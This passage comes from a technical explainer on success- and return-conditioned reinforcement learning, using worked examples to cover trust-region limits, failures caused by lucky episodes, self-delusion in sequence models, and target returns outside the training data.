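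The content of the new instructions matters. On a microwave-closing task, the trained policy reached 94% success, but success fell to 0% when Xu and colleagues shuffled the new instructions among groups and left the scores unchanged. They also adapted an earlier method that imitates relabeled attempts. After 20 training steps on one of the four task sets, it succeeded 1.5% of the time, compared with 22.8% for GRPO and 29.1% for Learning from Hindsight. The imitation method might do better with more tuning, but in this test relabeling helped only when training also compared good attempts with bad ones.

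## What policy results from conditioning on success

In the A/B example, conditioning on success raised the success rate from 26% to 38.5%, while always choosing B would give 80%. Russo explained why the improvement stops there by proving that the success-conditioned policy exactly solves an optimization problem. To a first approximation, it improves the success rate as much as possible while staying within a certain distance of the behavior policy, and that distance is determined by the data. The theorem applies to episodes with a yes-or-no success label.

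### Action-influence

The *value* of a state is the chance of success from there if the behavior policy makes all the choices, which is 0.26 in the A/B example. An action's *advantage* is its success rate minus that value, so A has an advantage of −0.06 and B of 0.54. In these terms the conditioning formula becomes:

**new probability = old probability × (1 + advantage / value)**

For B this gives 0.10 × (1 + 0.54 / 0.26), or 30.8%, as before.

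Russo's *action-influence* measures how much the choice of action affects success at a given state. It is the squared coefficient of variation of the actions' success rates, which is their variance divided by the square of their mean, with each action weighted by how often the behavior policy takes it. Action-influence is zero if the behavior policy always takes the same action, or if all the actions it takes succeed equally often.

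At every state, action-influence exactly equals two other quantities. One is the *relative advantage*, the fraction by which the success rate rises if the new policy chooses the next action and the behavior policy makes all later choices. The other is the *chi-squared divergence* between the two policies, which measures the size of the policy change by dividing the squared change in each action's probability by its old probability and summing over actions. In the A/B example, the standard deviation is 0.18 and conditioning moves 0.2077 of probability from A to B.

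| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Action-influence | (0.18 / 0.26)² | 0.479 |
| Relative advantage | (0.3846 − 0.26) / 0.26 | 0.479 |
| Policy change | 0.2077² / 0.9 + 0.2077² / 0.1 | 0.479 |

The proof starts from the formula above, in which each action's probability changes by the fraction advantage / value. The chi-squared divergence is the average square of this change under the behavior policy, and action-influence is the average square of advantage / value, so the two are equal. The relative advantage is the average of advantage / value under the *new* policy, which weights each action by 1 + advantage / value relative to the behavior policy. The 1 contributes zero because advantages average to zero under the behavior policy, and the other term gives the same average square.

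### The optimization problem

Many reinforcement learning methods improve a policy in steps. Each step maximizes an estimate of the gain within a *trust region*, a limit on how far the policy may move. The methods need this limit because the estimate is only first-order. It adds up the new policy's advantages at the states the old policy visits, and ignores changes in how often the new policy visits each state.

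Russo proved that the success-conditioned policy achieves the largest first-order gain of any policy whose total chi-squared divergence from the behavior policy does not exceed the total action-influence. Both totals weight each state by how often it occurs in successful episodes.

The A/B example has only one state, so the limit is 0.479. Moving a probability of x from A to B raises the success rate by 0.6x and produces a divergence of x² / 0.09. The divergence reaches the limit at x = 0.2077, which is exactly how much probability conditioning moves. Always choosing B would give a divergence of 9, almost 19 times the limit. With more than two actions, the best way to divide up the change is to change each action's probability by a fraction proportional to its advantage, as conditioning does.

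The theorem does not show that the limit is sensible, since the data in the A/B example would justify a much larger move toward B.

The actual gain can be larger than the first-order estimate. If the warehouse cart has to pass two forks in a row, each with the same choices and success rates as the A/B example, the behavior policy succeeds in 0.26², or 6.8%, of episodes. Each fork has an action-influence of 0.479 and every successful episode passes both, so the first-order estimate is a relative gain of 96%. The success-conditioned policy succeeds in 14.8% of episodes, a gain of 119%, because it also reaches the second fork more often. Russo proved that the success rate from any state rises by at least the fraction given by that state's action-influence, so it never falls.

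### Failure by standing still

Russo's example of failure is a two-armed bandit, where each episode is a single choice between two arms. Arm 1 succeeds 49.5% of the time and arm 2 50.5%. The behavior policy picks each arm half the time, so it succeeds in 50% of episodes.

Of the successes, 49.5% come from arm 1 and 50.5% from arm 2. The success-conditioned policy picks the arms in those proportions, so its success rate is 0.495² + 0.505², or 0.50005. Always choosing arm 2 would give 0.505. Conditioning therefore closes 1% of the gap between 0.5 and 0.505, however much data there is. A learner that compared the two arms' success rates could find the better arm, because after 100,000 pulls of each, the difference would be more than four standard errors.

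This failure is harmless because the new policy is almost the same as the old one and slightly better. It can also be detected before anyone runs the new policy. Action-influence here is only 0.0001, so by the identity the policy change is equally small. Russo measures the change by running the old and new models on successful episodes held out from training and comparing their full action probabilities at each state. This requires no new episodes or success labels.

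The measurement has two limits. A small change does not show that the behavior policy was good, because action-influence would be zero if the operators always chose A, even though B is four times as successful. And a large change predicts a large gain only if the model has learned the success-conditioned policy. A network that overfitted a few successes could move far from the behavior policy without a matching gain. Russo leaves open how well the measure works in realistic training.

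### Comparison with KL limits

Standard trust-region methods measure policy change by the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between two policies' action probabilities, taken over actions from the first policy. Its value therefore depends on which policy comes first. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015), which introduced the best-known method of this type, puts the old policy first and leaves the limit on the divergence for the user to choose. Other methods put the new policy first. Usage of "forward" also varies. Russo uses it for new-first, and *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) uses it for old-first.

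The divergence with the old policy first is infinite if the new policy drops any action that the old one took. The chi-squared divergence stays finite in this case. It equals 1/q − 1 when the new policy always chooses an action that had probability q under the old one, so dropping B and always choosing A gives only 0.11. But the chi-squared divergence grows quickly when a policy shifts toward actions that used to be rare.

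The table shows the highest probability that a rare action can reach if each divergence has a limit of 0.5.

| Probability under behavior policy | Chi-squared | KL, new policy first | KL, old policy first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.0% | 22% | 42% |
| 0.01% | 0.72% | 8.6% | 39% |
| 0.0001% | 0.07% | 5.1% | 39% |

The same number is stricter for some measures than for others, so the trend down each column is more informative than a comparison across a row. Russo proved that for a rare action with probability δ, the maximum shrinks in proportion to √δ under chi-squared and 1 / log(1/δ) under new-first KL. So when the original probability falls by a factor of 100, the chi-squared maximum falls by a factor of about ten, while the new-first KL maximum falls much less. Old-first KL hardly restricts rare actions because it mainly penalizes dropping common ones.

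Some researchers choose chi-squared because it is stricter. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) uses it when training language models on a fixed set of preference data, and notes that a limit on chi-squared also limits new-first KL, but not vice versa. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) compared penalties in five environments where a policy could score well on a flawed reward while doing badly on the true one. Chi-squared often prevented this better than KL.

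The guarantee that performance will not fall does not depend on chi-squared. Frans, Park and colleagues (2025) proved in *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator* that multiplying each action's probability by any non-negative, increasing function of its exact advantage, then rescaling, gives a policy at least as good as the original. Plain success conditioning uses the linear function 1 + advantage / value, which has no setting to adjust. A penalty on new-first KL gives the exponential function exp(advantage / β), and the user chooses β. In the A/B example, the policy would choose B 17% of the time with a β of 1 and 98% of the time with a β of 0.1.

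In practice, methods with KL limits use estimated advantages and networks that cannot represent every policy. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) bounds how far performance can fall in a KL trust-region step, and the bound depends on the limit the user sets. Success conditioning also loses its guarantee that performance won't fall when a network only approximates the conditioned policy.

### What the guarantee requires

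The guarantee applies to the exact success-conditioned policy, but a trained network only approximates it. How much the network's errors matter depends on where they occur, and the states in successful episodes can differ from those the new policy will visit. Suppose the cart's wheels slip in 20% of episodes, whatever the driver does, and the cart slides into a cluttered aisle. It then reaches the dock only 5% of the time, compared with 80% otherwise. In 10,000 episodes, 2,000 enter the aisle and 100 of those succeed, while 6,400 of the other 8,000 succeed. The aisle appears in only 1.5% of the successful episodes. The new policy copies the actions in those episodes but can't prevent the slips, so it will still enter the aisle 20% of the time, 13 times the rate in its training data. A network could predict successful actions very accurately overall and still drive badly in the aisle.

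Russo's bound on the damage includes this mismatch:

**difference in success rate ≤ √(M × excess loss / 2)**

The excess loss is how much worse the network predicts the actions in a successful episode than the exact policy would. M is the largest value, over all states, of how often the exact policy visits a state divided by how often that state occurs in successful episodes. (The main text of Russo's paper inverts this ratio, but the proof uses the version given here.) With an excess loss of 0.01, the success rate could be off by up to 7 percentage points if M is 1, and by up to 25 points if M is 13. If every action has a fixed result, as in text generation, the exact policy visits each state as often as it occurs in successful episodes, so M is 1.

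The success label also has to represent what the user wants. For returns scaled between 0 and 1, Russo does this faithfully by labeling each episode a success with probability equal to its return. An episode with a return of 0.7 has a 70% chance of being labeled a success, and a policy's success rate equals its average return. A return threshold is only a proxy for average return, so the guarantee does not carry over.

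The state must contain enough information to explain the behavior policy's actions. Suppose a careful operator happens to prefer the east aisle and a careless one the west. If the state doesn't identify the operator, conditioning on success favors the east aisle even if it is slower, because the careful operator, who succeeds more often, usually drives there. The guarantee also compares the new policy only with the behavior policy that produced the data. In the wet-floor example, that policy was a blend of the policies for both goals. Relabeling improved on the blend by 4%, exactly the relative gain that its action-influence implies, but still did worse than the original policy, which took the goal as an input.

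Russo's theorem describes one round of conditioning. The same guarantee holds for every later round if the updates are exact and use fresh data from each new policy, but Russo left open where repeated rounds would lead. Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021), in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum*, had already studied the same update under another name. They proved that it converges to the best policy if all rewards are positive and the first policy gives every action some probability. Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, extended the result to first policies that leave out some actions. Repeated rounds then converge to the best policy that uses only the actions the first policy took.

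They also put upper bounds on the number of rounds. For problems with a single choice, the number grows at most with the logarithm of the accuracy required. In the A/B example, each round multiplies the odds of B by four, so the policy chooses B 99% of the time after five rounds. Russo's bandit would need about 230 rounds to choose the better arm that often. For longer problems with discounted rewards, the bound grows as a power of the accuracy required, and that power can be arbitrarily large. Typical problems may need far fewer rounds. With standard dynamic programming, the number grows only logarithmically. Brun and Sun suggest that the slowness can help by avoiding abrupt changes and keeping every action the first policy took available for further sampling.

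## When success came from luck

Some of the best recorded episodes went well only by chance, and a return-conditioned model copies their actions as readily as those in skillful episodes. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) demonstrated the problem with a gambling task. One action always gives a reward of 1. Another gives 1 or −6 with equal probability, for an average of −2.5. Suppose 1,000 recorded episodes contain 500 of each action. All 500 safe choices end with a return of 1, and so do about 250 of the gambles.

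Given a target return of 1, the model therefore gambles in 250 of 750 cases, or a third of the time. Its average return is 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5), or about −0.17, when it could have had 1 every time. More data would not help, because the model would only match these proportions more closely. Q-learning avoids the mistake because it estimates the average return that follows each action, which is −2.5 for gambling and 1 for not gambling.

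The 2021 benchmark results showed little sign of this problem. *Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (Villaflor, Huang and colleagues, 2022) points out that the D4RL tasks are mostly deterministic and the Atari games only weakly random.

### Outcomes that a model can reliably reach

Paster and colleagues proved that this kind of training can reliably reach an outcome only if, once we know the history and the action, learning the outcome doesn't change the probabilities of what happens next. The gambling task fails this condition because a gamble has a 50% chance of winning, but that rises to 100% once we know the return was 1.

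To see why the condition matters, we can split the probability of a recorded trajectory, given its outcome, into two parts:

**P(trajectory | outcome) = P(actions | history, outcome) × P(world's responses | history, actions, outcome)**

Each part is a product over all the steps. The model learns the first part and reproduces it when it runs. The environment supplies the second part, but its actual responses depend only on the history and the actions, not on the target a user typed in. So the new episodes resemble the recorded successes only if the outcome makes no difference to the second part. In a deterministic environment the outcome never makes a difference, because the history and the actions already determine each response.

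This suggests replacing the return with a label that contains no information about luck. Paster and colleagues' method, ESPER, sorts trajectories into groups and labels each trajectory with the average return of its group. One network assigns the groups, and a second uses them to help predict the environment's next state. Training penalizes the first network whenever the groups improve that prediction. In the gambling task, winning and losing gambles share a group with a label of −2.5, and the safe choices get a label of 1. A model trained on these labels and given a target of 1 always makes the safe choice.

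In the gambling experiment, ordinary return conditioning averaged −0.02, while conservative Q-learning and ESPER both averaged 1.0. Paster and colleagues also used Connect Four and 2048, a puzzle in which new number tiles appear at random. Across their tasks, ordinary return-conditioned models fell short of their target returns, while ESPER came much closer.

Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *Dichotomy of Control*, object that ESPER does not account for randomness in rewards. They also note that two groups can have the same average return but behave very differently. If some operators always took the north aisle and others the south, and both averaged 7, a target of 7 would produce a blend of the two, which might be worse than either. According to Wang, Yang and colleagues, in *Critic-Guided Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, the return-to-go can also drift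 at run time to values that don't match any label, because the labels are averages but the program subtracts actual rewards from the target.

### How much randomness is too much

Brandfonbrener and colleagues worked out how far a return-conditioned policy can fall short of its target when the environment is almost deterministic. Their Theorem 1 assumes unlimited data and a perfect model, with rewards between 0 and 1, and makes three further assumptions:

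1. *Return coverage.* From every starting state, the target return occurs in at least a fraction α of recorded episodes.
2. *Near determinism.* Every action in every state has a usual reward and a usual next state, and anything else happens with a probability of at most ε. The starting state can still be random.
3. *Consistency.* The target falls by the amount of each reward received, as it does in a decision transformer.

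For episodes of H steps, the theorem then states:

**average target − average return achieved ≤ ε × (1/α + 2) × H²**

In a ten-step task with an ε of 0.001 and an α of 0.1, the shortfall is at most 1.2 out of a possible return of 10. If the target is ten times rarer, the bound rises to 10.2, which exceeds the largest possible return and so guarantees nothing. Rare targets are risky because a small amount of luck can account for most of the episodes that reached them. They also cause problems when data are limited, even if luck plays no part. When ε is zero, the bound is zero, and a user who sets the target to the best achievable return gets the best policy, provided that return occurs in the data. Dynamic programming does not require near determinism or a well-chosen target.

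A better target return can sometimes fix the problem. In one of Brandfonbrener and colleagues' examples, with ε set to 1%, one action always returns 0.99, while another returns 1 with 1% probability and 0 otherwise. The behavior policy chooses each action half the time and averages 0.5. Only the second action can return 1, so a model given a target of 1 always chooses it and averages 0.01. Lowering the target to 0.99 makes the model always choose the first action, so it averages 0.99.

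In another example, no target works. The better of two actions pays 1 in 90% of tries and the worse pays 1 in 10%, but the behavior policy chooses the better action only 10% of the time. (Brandfonbrener and colleagues use ε for all these small probabilities, and 10% makes the counts easy to follow.) In 1,000 episodes, the expected counts are:

| Action | Episodes | Return of 1 | Return of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
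| Better | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Worse | 900 | 90 | 810 |

With a target of 1, the model picks each action half the time and averages 0.5, although always choosing the better action would average 0.9. With a target of 0, it picks the better action about 1% of the time. The data contain only returns of 0 and 1, so there are no other targets to try.

These two failures have different causes. Russo attributes "counting on luck" to a success criterion that doesn't match what the user wants, which explains the first example well. A return of exactly 1 is a poor proxy for a high average return, and conditioning on it produces a policy far worse than the behavior policy. Under Russo's labeling scheme, which labels an episode a success with probability equal to its return, the model chooses the reliable action 99% of the time and averages 0.98. The scheme changes nothing in the second example, where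 every return is already 0 or 1. There, conditioning raises the average from 0.18 to 0.5, consistent with the improvement guarantee, and the remaining shortfall comes from staying close to a bad behavior policy.

Searching over predicted futures does not avoid the first kind of error. Villaflor and colleagues describe a choice between an action that returns 10 or −10 with equal probability, for an average of 0, and another that returns 6 or 4, for an average of 5. A decision transformer with a target of 10, the highest return in the data, always takes the first action. The Trajectory Transformer does too, because its beam search ranks whole predicted sequences by return, and the top-ranked sequence is the one in which the first action returns 10. In effect, the search selects the environment's response along with the action. Diffusion planners that generate future states can be optimistic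 in the same way.

Such optimism could be dangerous in driving, which is Villaflor and colleagues' main concern. The same turn across an intersection may succeed or end in a crash, depending on what another driver intends. Lowering the target return does not solve this, since it can make the car drive too cautiously when traffic is favorable.

### When a model treats its own actions as evidence

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, trace such errors to a confusion between observing an action and choosing one. Their simplest example has two boxes, one with a prize and the other with a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box, so in the recorded data the opened box always contains the prize.

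A model trained on these records has to choose a box with no information about where the prize is. It picks box 1 at random, adds that choice to its context and predicts what will be inside. Since box 1 always held the prize when the expert opened it, the model predicts a prize with certainty, though the true chance is 50%. Ortega and colleagues call this a *self-delusion*. The model treats its own random choice as evidence of where the prize is, as if the choice had been made by the expert, who knew.

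The correct calculation treats the model's action as an *intervention*, written do(action) in the mathematics of causation. An intervention sets the action from outside, so the action no longer depends on whatever caused it in the data. The probability that the prize is in box 1 then stays at 50% until the model sees the contents.

Ortega and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a goal or return that the user specifies. Conditioning on the desired result changes the model's probabilities for hidden facts, although nobody has learned anything about them. In the gambling task, we can imagine that someone tosses a fair coin before each choice and hides the result, and that a gamble wins only if the coin landed heads. Among episodes with a return of 1, the coin landed heads two-thirds of the time, because tails gives that return only to players who played safe. A user who enters a target of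 1 makes the model act as if the coin had a two-thirds chance of heads, and as if heads were certain whenever it gambles.

The error can grow over a longer run. In an experiment by Ortega and colleagues, an expert faces five slot machines, one that pays out 75% of the time and four that pay out 25% of the time. The expert knows which machine is best but picks it only 60% of the time, and each of the others 10%. A model had to imitate this expert for 20 rounds without knowing which machine was best. When it treated its own past choices as evidence, one of three runs settled on the best machine and the other two mostly stuck with a bad one. When it treated them as interventions, all three runs tried several machines and ended up mostly on the best.

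Three runs are few, but the arithmetic shows why the error persists. Suppose the model picks machine 3. An expert is six times as likely to pick machine 3 when it is the best as when another machine is, so counting the choice as evidence multiplies the odds for machine 3 over any other machine by six. If machine 3 then fails to pay, those odds fall only by a factor of three, which leaves them twice as high as before the choice.

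A decision transformer's context also contains its own earlier actions. Chen and colleagues suggested that the context helps the network identify which policy produced the data. If so, one clumsy move early in a run could make the model continue as a clumsy policy would. A language model's earlier output likewise becomes part of its input. Ortega and colleagues illustrate this with an imagined fast-food assistant that keeps returning to its own mistaken claim about the menu.

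Ortega and colleagues propose changing the training. The model chooses an action, which goes into the context, and an expert who knows the hidden facts then reveals what the right action would have been. Training scores the model on the expert's action, so the model never learns to treat its own choices as clues to those facts. This requires an expert who can respond to situations the model creates. They considered the problem open when only a fixed record is available, and more recordings of the same kind would not solve it. But they expect the error to be small when the observations already reveal most of what the expert knew.

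### Comparison with evidential decision theory

Philosophers have long argued over a similar distinction. *Evidential decision theory* recommends the action with the highest average outcome given that the agent takes it, while *causal decision theory* recommends the action with the best effects. The two can disagree when a hidden factor influences both the action and the outcome.

In that situation, a return-conditioned model does lean the evidential way. Take again the careful operator who prefers the east aisle and the careless one who prefers the west, each driving half the recorded episodes, with nothing in the state to tell them apart. For both of them, the west aisle raises the chance of success by 5 percentage points:

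| Operator | Share of trips by east aisle | Success by east aisle | Success by west aisle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 90% | 80% | 85% |
| Careless | 10% | 30% | 35% |

Over all the episodes, 75% of trips by the east aisle succeeded, compared with 40% by the west aisle, because the careful operator nearly always went east. Evidential reasoning from these totals leads to choosing east, while causal reasoning leads to choosing west, which is the better aisle no matter who drives. The model goes east 65% of the time when conditioned on success.

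The comparison fails in the gambling task. Nothing hidden influenced the recorded choices, and Ortega and colleagues show that in such cases conditioning on an action gives the same prediction as intervening on it. An evidential decision-maker would play safe, as a causal one would, because gambles average −2.5 and safe choices average 1. The model still gambles a third of the time. Under both theories, the decision-maker predicts the outcome of each action, whereas a return-conditioned model predicts which action probably came before a given outcome, so it can choose badly even where the two theories agree.

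The model only reproduces each action's share of the episodes that reached the target, so it also doesn't pick a best action by either standard. Defenders of evidential decision theory could also reject the prize-and-frog case as an example of their view. A decision-maker who knows it is guessing should include that fact in its evidence, and a guess is not evidence of where the prize is. The model makes its mistake because its training data contain no guesses.

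### Repairs and their costs

Most repairs bring back some form of averaging over episodes, which return conditioning had managed without.

Yang and colleagues' method, *dichotomy of control*, replaces the return with a learned summary of what happens over the next 20 steps. The summary may contain information about future actions, but training penalizes it for containing anything about future rewards or states that the history and the current action don't already reveal. The usual way of limiting a learned summary penalizes all information about the future equally. A general penalty strong enough to remove information about luck also prevents the summary from distinguishing one kind of behavior from another.

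Because a summary is not a number that a user can set high, the method needs two more learned components: one that proposes summaries from the starting state and one that estimates the average return for each. The program samples many summaries, keeps the one with the highest estimate and conditions the policy on it. Yang and colleagues proved that the policy's actual average return then equals the estimate, assuming that the data reflect the real environment and every network has learned perfectly.

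They tested dichotomy of control on the two-action problem that no target return could fix. With 1,000 samples, the method came close to the best possible average at every setting they tried, while return conditioning still favored neither action. They also used FrozenLake, a grid world where the agent often slips sideways, and replaced some of the recorded actions with random ones. With 30% random actions, the method and a decision transformer did about equally well. With 70%, the decision transformer was hardly better than behavior cloning, while dichotomy of control still performed reasonably. So the method's advantage depended on the quality of the data as well as the amount of chance. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the method still cannot join good parts of different trajectories.

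Villaflor and colleagues instead train separate models of the policy and the world, each with a small set of codes. A policy code might stand for following the next car closely or keeping a distance, and a world code for an oncoming car turning or going straight. The program tries every policy code against every world code and picks the behavior whose worst predicted result is best. If one behavior could return 10 or −10 and another 6 or 4, it correctly picks the second, because 4 is better than −10. Each code stays fixed over the planning period, which keeps the number of combinations manageable.

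This method outperformed earlier ones on simulated driving tasks, but it plans for the worst case rather than maximizing the average return. A worst-case planner would choose an action that always returns 1 over one that returns 100 in 99% of cases and 0 otherwise. That may suit a car at an intersection better than a warehouse cart. Yang and colleagues also object that the codes can still carry information about luck, which the policy cannot reproduce.

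The critic-guided decision transformer (Wang et al., 2024) keeps the target return and adds a *critic*, a network that estimates the mean and spread of the returns that followed each action in the data. Training penalizes both the usual difference between the policy's proposed action and the recorded one, and the gap between the target return and the critic's estimate for the proposed action. A lucky episode has less influence because the critic's estimate for a gamble also reflects the times it failed.

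On the same two-action problem, with 10,000 samples, this model also came close to the best possible result. On the nine D4RL locomotion datasets it averaged 82.4, compared with 77.7 for Wang and colleagues' own run of the decision transformer. More than two-thirds of that gain came from one dataset, medium Hopper, where the score rose from 67.5 to 96.9. These tasks are mostly deterministic, so the two-action problem is essentially the only evidence of how the model handles luck. The critic may also overestimate actions that are rare in the data, so Wang and colleagues stop its training early and keep the copying error to restrain its influence.

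Yang and Zhang's Q-Align DT (2026) also ties the target to estimated values. Russo's relabeling (2026) takes much less computation because it needs no extra network. But it only removes the mismatch between the success label and the average return, and the policy can still stay too close to a poor behavior policy.

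## Asking for returns outside the training data

If no recorded episode reached the target return, the conditioning formula is undefined. P(outcome | state) and P(outcome | state, action) are zero for every action, so the weight on each action is 0/0. The training loss doesn't determine the network's output for such a return either, because it is computed only on returns that occur in the data. Suppose no recorded trip earned the warehouse cart more than 7, and a user enters 12 as the target. The network still outputs an action, because it processes 12 like any other number, but that action depends only on how the network happens to generalize.

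*Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026) describes it as general practice to start a decision transformer with a target return above the theoretical maximum, in the hope of getting higher returns.

### What happens when the target is too high

In experiments, as the target return rose beyond the returns in the training data, the achieved return kept rising, levelled off or collapsed. In some cases, it hardly depended on the target at any level.

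The best-known evidence for continued improvement comes from the Atari game Seaquest. Chen and colleagues plotted achieved returns against requested returns, including targets above the best return in the data, and concluded that the decision transformer can sometimes extrapolate. Their scores make this doubtful. In the main test, the Seaquest target was 1,450 points, about five times the best return in the data, so that best return was about 290. The decision transformer averaged 1,129 points, but a behavior clone, which receives no target, averaged 969. Most of the decision transformer's excess over 290 therefore can't come from requesting a higher return. In Qbert, the same arithmetic gives a best recorded return of about 500, yet the clone averaged 2,464 and the decision transformer 2,216. A clone should not score three to five times as much as the best episode it copied, so the recorded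 returns and the test scores may be on different scales.

Nguyen, Zheng and Grover (2022), in *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found that the decision transformer's achieved return stayed roughly level when the target passed the best return in the data, on three datasets for the simulated Walker robot. Scores on the medium HalfCheetah data fit this pattern. The decision transformer scored 42.6 when Chen and colleagues set the target to half the expert return, and 42.5 when Nguyen and colleagues set it to the full expert return.

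Testing a full range of targets, rather than just two, can show whether a model's score plateaus or doesn't depend on the target at all. Yang and Zhang tested targets from the lowest to the highest D4RL reference return in steps of 100 points, with 30 episodes for each. They summarized each sweep by the root-mean-square difference between requested and achieved scores. If the targets are spread evenly from 0 to 100, a model that always scores s has an error of √(833 + (s − 50)²), which is at least 28.9. The table compares this with the measured errors on the medium HalfCheetah data.

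| Model | Benchmark score | Error if it always earned that score | Measured error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision transformer | 42.6 | 29.8 | 29.2 |
| QT | 51.4 | 28.9 | 28.1 |
| QCS | 59.0 | 30.2 | 28.9 |
| Q-Align DT | 65.3 | 32.7 | 12.4 |

The decision transformer, QT and QCS did little better than they would have without a target input. A single policy produced these data, so training included few examples of very different returns. This can't fully explain the result, because the decision transformer also did poorly on the medium-replay data, which mix good and bad episodes. Its error there was 30.9, close to the 31.8 that a constant score would give.

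RvS, the simple network without history, can perform very poorly when its target is the expert return. On a scale where random actions score 0, it scored 16.2 with the medium HalfCheetah data and −0.4 with medium-replay. Emmons and colleagues had reported much better results because they tuned the target for each environment, which requires trial runs.

### Why some networks collapse

Nguyen and colleagues attribute the difference to how the return enters the network. In a decision transformer, the return-to-go is a separate token, so the attention layers can give it little weight. RvS feeds the state and the desired average reward into the same fully connected layers, which makes the return harder to ignore. They tested this explanation by modifying a decision transformer to join the return and the state into one token at each step. The return it achieved then depended strongly on the target,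 and fell quickly once the target left the range of the data.

This experiment shows that the separate token matters, but not that attention gives less weight to unfamiliar returns in particular, since the model may make little use of any return. Nguyen and colleagues call the decision transformer reliable because high targets do not harm its performance, while Yang and Zhang consider its insensitivity to the target a fault. A model that ignores its target would fit both descriptions, because an absurd target would do no damage but the user could not steer the model by changing the target.

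Stability also depends on the training data. On Walker, RvS remained stable when trained on the medium and medium-expert datasets, but its performance collapsed with medium-replay, where most episodes had low returns.

### Two repairs

Nguyen and colleagues' first repair, *trajectory weighting*, changes how often training uses each episode. They sort the episodes into 20 bins by return and draw from each bin with a probability proportional to:

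**f / (f + 0.01) × exp(−(R_max − R) / κ)**

Here f is the bin's share of all episodes, R is its average return, R_max is the best return in the data, and κ is the gap between R_max and the 90th-percentile return. The first factor removes most of the advantage of common bins, since it is 0.98 for a bin with half the episodes and 0.5 for a bin with 1% of them. The second factor favors high returns. If the larger of these bins lies 3κ below R_max and the smaller is at R_max, training draws from the smaller bin about ten times as often, although it holds a fiftieth as many episodes.

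The second repair, a *conservative penalty*, creates training examples with excessive targets. It raises the returns-to-go of the top 5% of episodes by a random amount, so that each total is at least R_max. Training then penalizes the network for departing from the recorded actions, so it learns to respond to excessive targets by imitating the best episodes. Applying the penalty to all episodes worked poorly on medium-replay data, because it taught the network to imitate bad episodes when given high targets.

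The scores below all use the expert return as the target.

| Data | RvS | RvS, both repairs | Decision transformer | Decision transformer, weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 16.2 | 42.2 | 42.5 | 41.6 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | −0.4 | 40.4 | 34.5 | 36.9 |
| Walker, medium-replay | 54.0 | 72.8 | 53.4 | 60.5 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 87.7 | 87.7 | 56.4 | 76.9 |
| Average of nine datasets | 64.6 | 76.5 | 66.7 | 71.9 |

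Weighting alone improved RvS at high targets, but its returns still dropped soon after the target passed the best return in the data. Adding the penalty removed the drop. On Hopper medium-replay, RvS did well without weighting or the penalty, so an expert-level target does not always cause a collapse.

A simpler remedy is to cap the target at the best return in the data, although on the medium Walker data, RvS did best with a target of 80% of that maximum.

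### Rare returns

Low return coverage makes a model more vulnerable to luck, as Theorem 1 showed, but it also causes trouble in a fully deterministic world because the network has few examples to learn from. Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved a bound on how much return a trained network loses compared with a perfectly trained one:

**loss of return ≤ (C / α) × H² × √(2L)**

L is the network's average prediction error, measured by KL divergence, and H is the number of steps. C limits how much more often the perfectly trained policy visits any state than the behavior policy did. α is the return coverage, which must hold at every state, not just at the start. Lowering α from 10% to 0.1% makes the bound 100 times as large. In the finite-data version, the part of the bound due to limited data shrinks only with the fourth root of the dataset's size. Offsetting a tenfold drop in coverage would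 therefore take 10,000 times as much data, although a network that generalizes well across returns could need far less.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues also constructed a deterministic example in which coverage shrinks exponentially with episode length. The first action leads to a good place or a poor one, and the behavior policy chooses each half the time. Each correct action earns 1 point in the good place and half a point in the poor one. After a wrong action, the agent earns nothing more. The behavior policy chooses the correct action 10% of the time in the good place and 50% in the poor one.

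Earning 3 points in the good place requires three correct actions in a row, which has a chance of 1 in 1,000, while the poor place requires six, which has a chance of 1 in 64. So most episodes with a return of 3 went to the poor place, and a model given a target of 3 will usually go there too. The same holds for any whole-number target from 1 up to about H/2, the most the poor place can yield. Only a higher target makes the model prefer the good place, and collecting one example of such a return takes on the order of 10^(H/2) episodes, or ten billion for a 20-step task. Dynamic programming needs examples only of the individual steps, and about 5% of episodes include a correct action in the good place.

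Neural networks had the same difficulty in a simulation where a point has to reach a goal region in the middle of a plane. The data came from a random walk that tended to move toward the top right. When the reward increased gradually toward the goal, return-conditioned models did well, though not as well as implicit Q-learning. They did poorly when only the goal gave a reward. When Brandfonbrener and colleagues also surrounded the goal with a ring that subtracted a point per step, the models did not achieve positive returns. A random walk that reached the goal usually spent longer in the ring than in the goal, so very few recorded episodes had a positive return.

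Trajectory weighting can help when good returns are rare but present in the training data. On the two medium-sized AntMaze tasks, it raised RvS's success rate from 0% to 26% on one and from 1% to 24% on the other.

### Drift during an episode

A target can also leave the range of the data partway through an episode. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes subtracting rewards from the target as a closed-loop control mechanism, because it keeps updating the model's input with actual results. But the subtraction doesn't adjust the target to what is still possible, so the warehouse cart's target became unreachable when its wheels slipped.

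A robot that falls short of an ambitious target has the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose it has 1,000 steps and a target of 3,600, but earns 2 points per step. With 10 steps left, its return-to-go is 1,620, while robots in the recorded episodes had very little left to earn at that point. RvS divides the return-to-go by the number of steps left, so its input rises from 3.6 points per step to 162. This increase may contribute to RvS's collapse, but it can't be the only cause, because the decision transformer with joined tokens uses undivided returns and also fails.

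One fix is to predict a new return-to-go at every step. *Generative Sequential Notification Optimization via Multi-Objective Decision Transformers* (2025) does this in a system for sending notifications. The model learns the distribution of returns-to-go given the history so far, and the program uses a chosen quantile of that distribution as the next target. This keeps the target close to the data, but the user can no longer request a specific total return.

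### Making the achieved return follow the target

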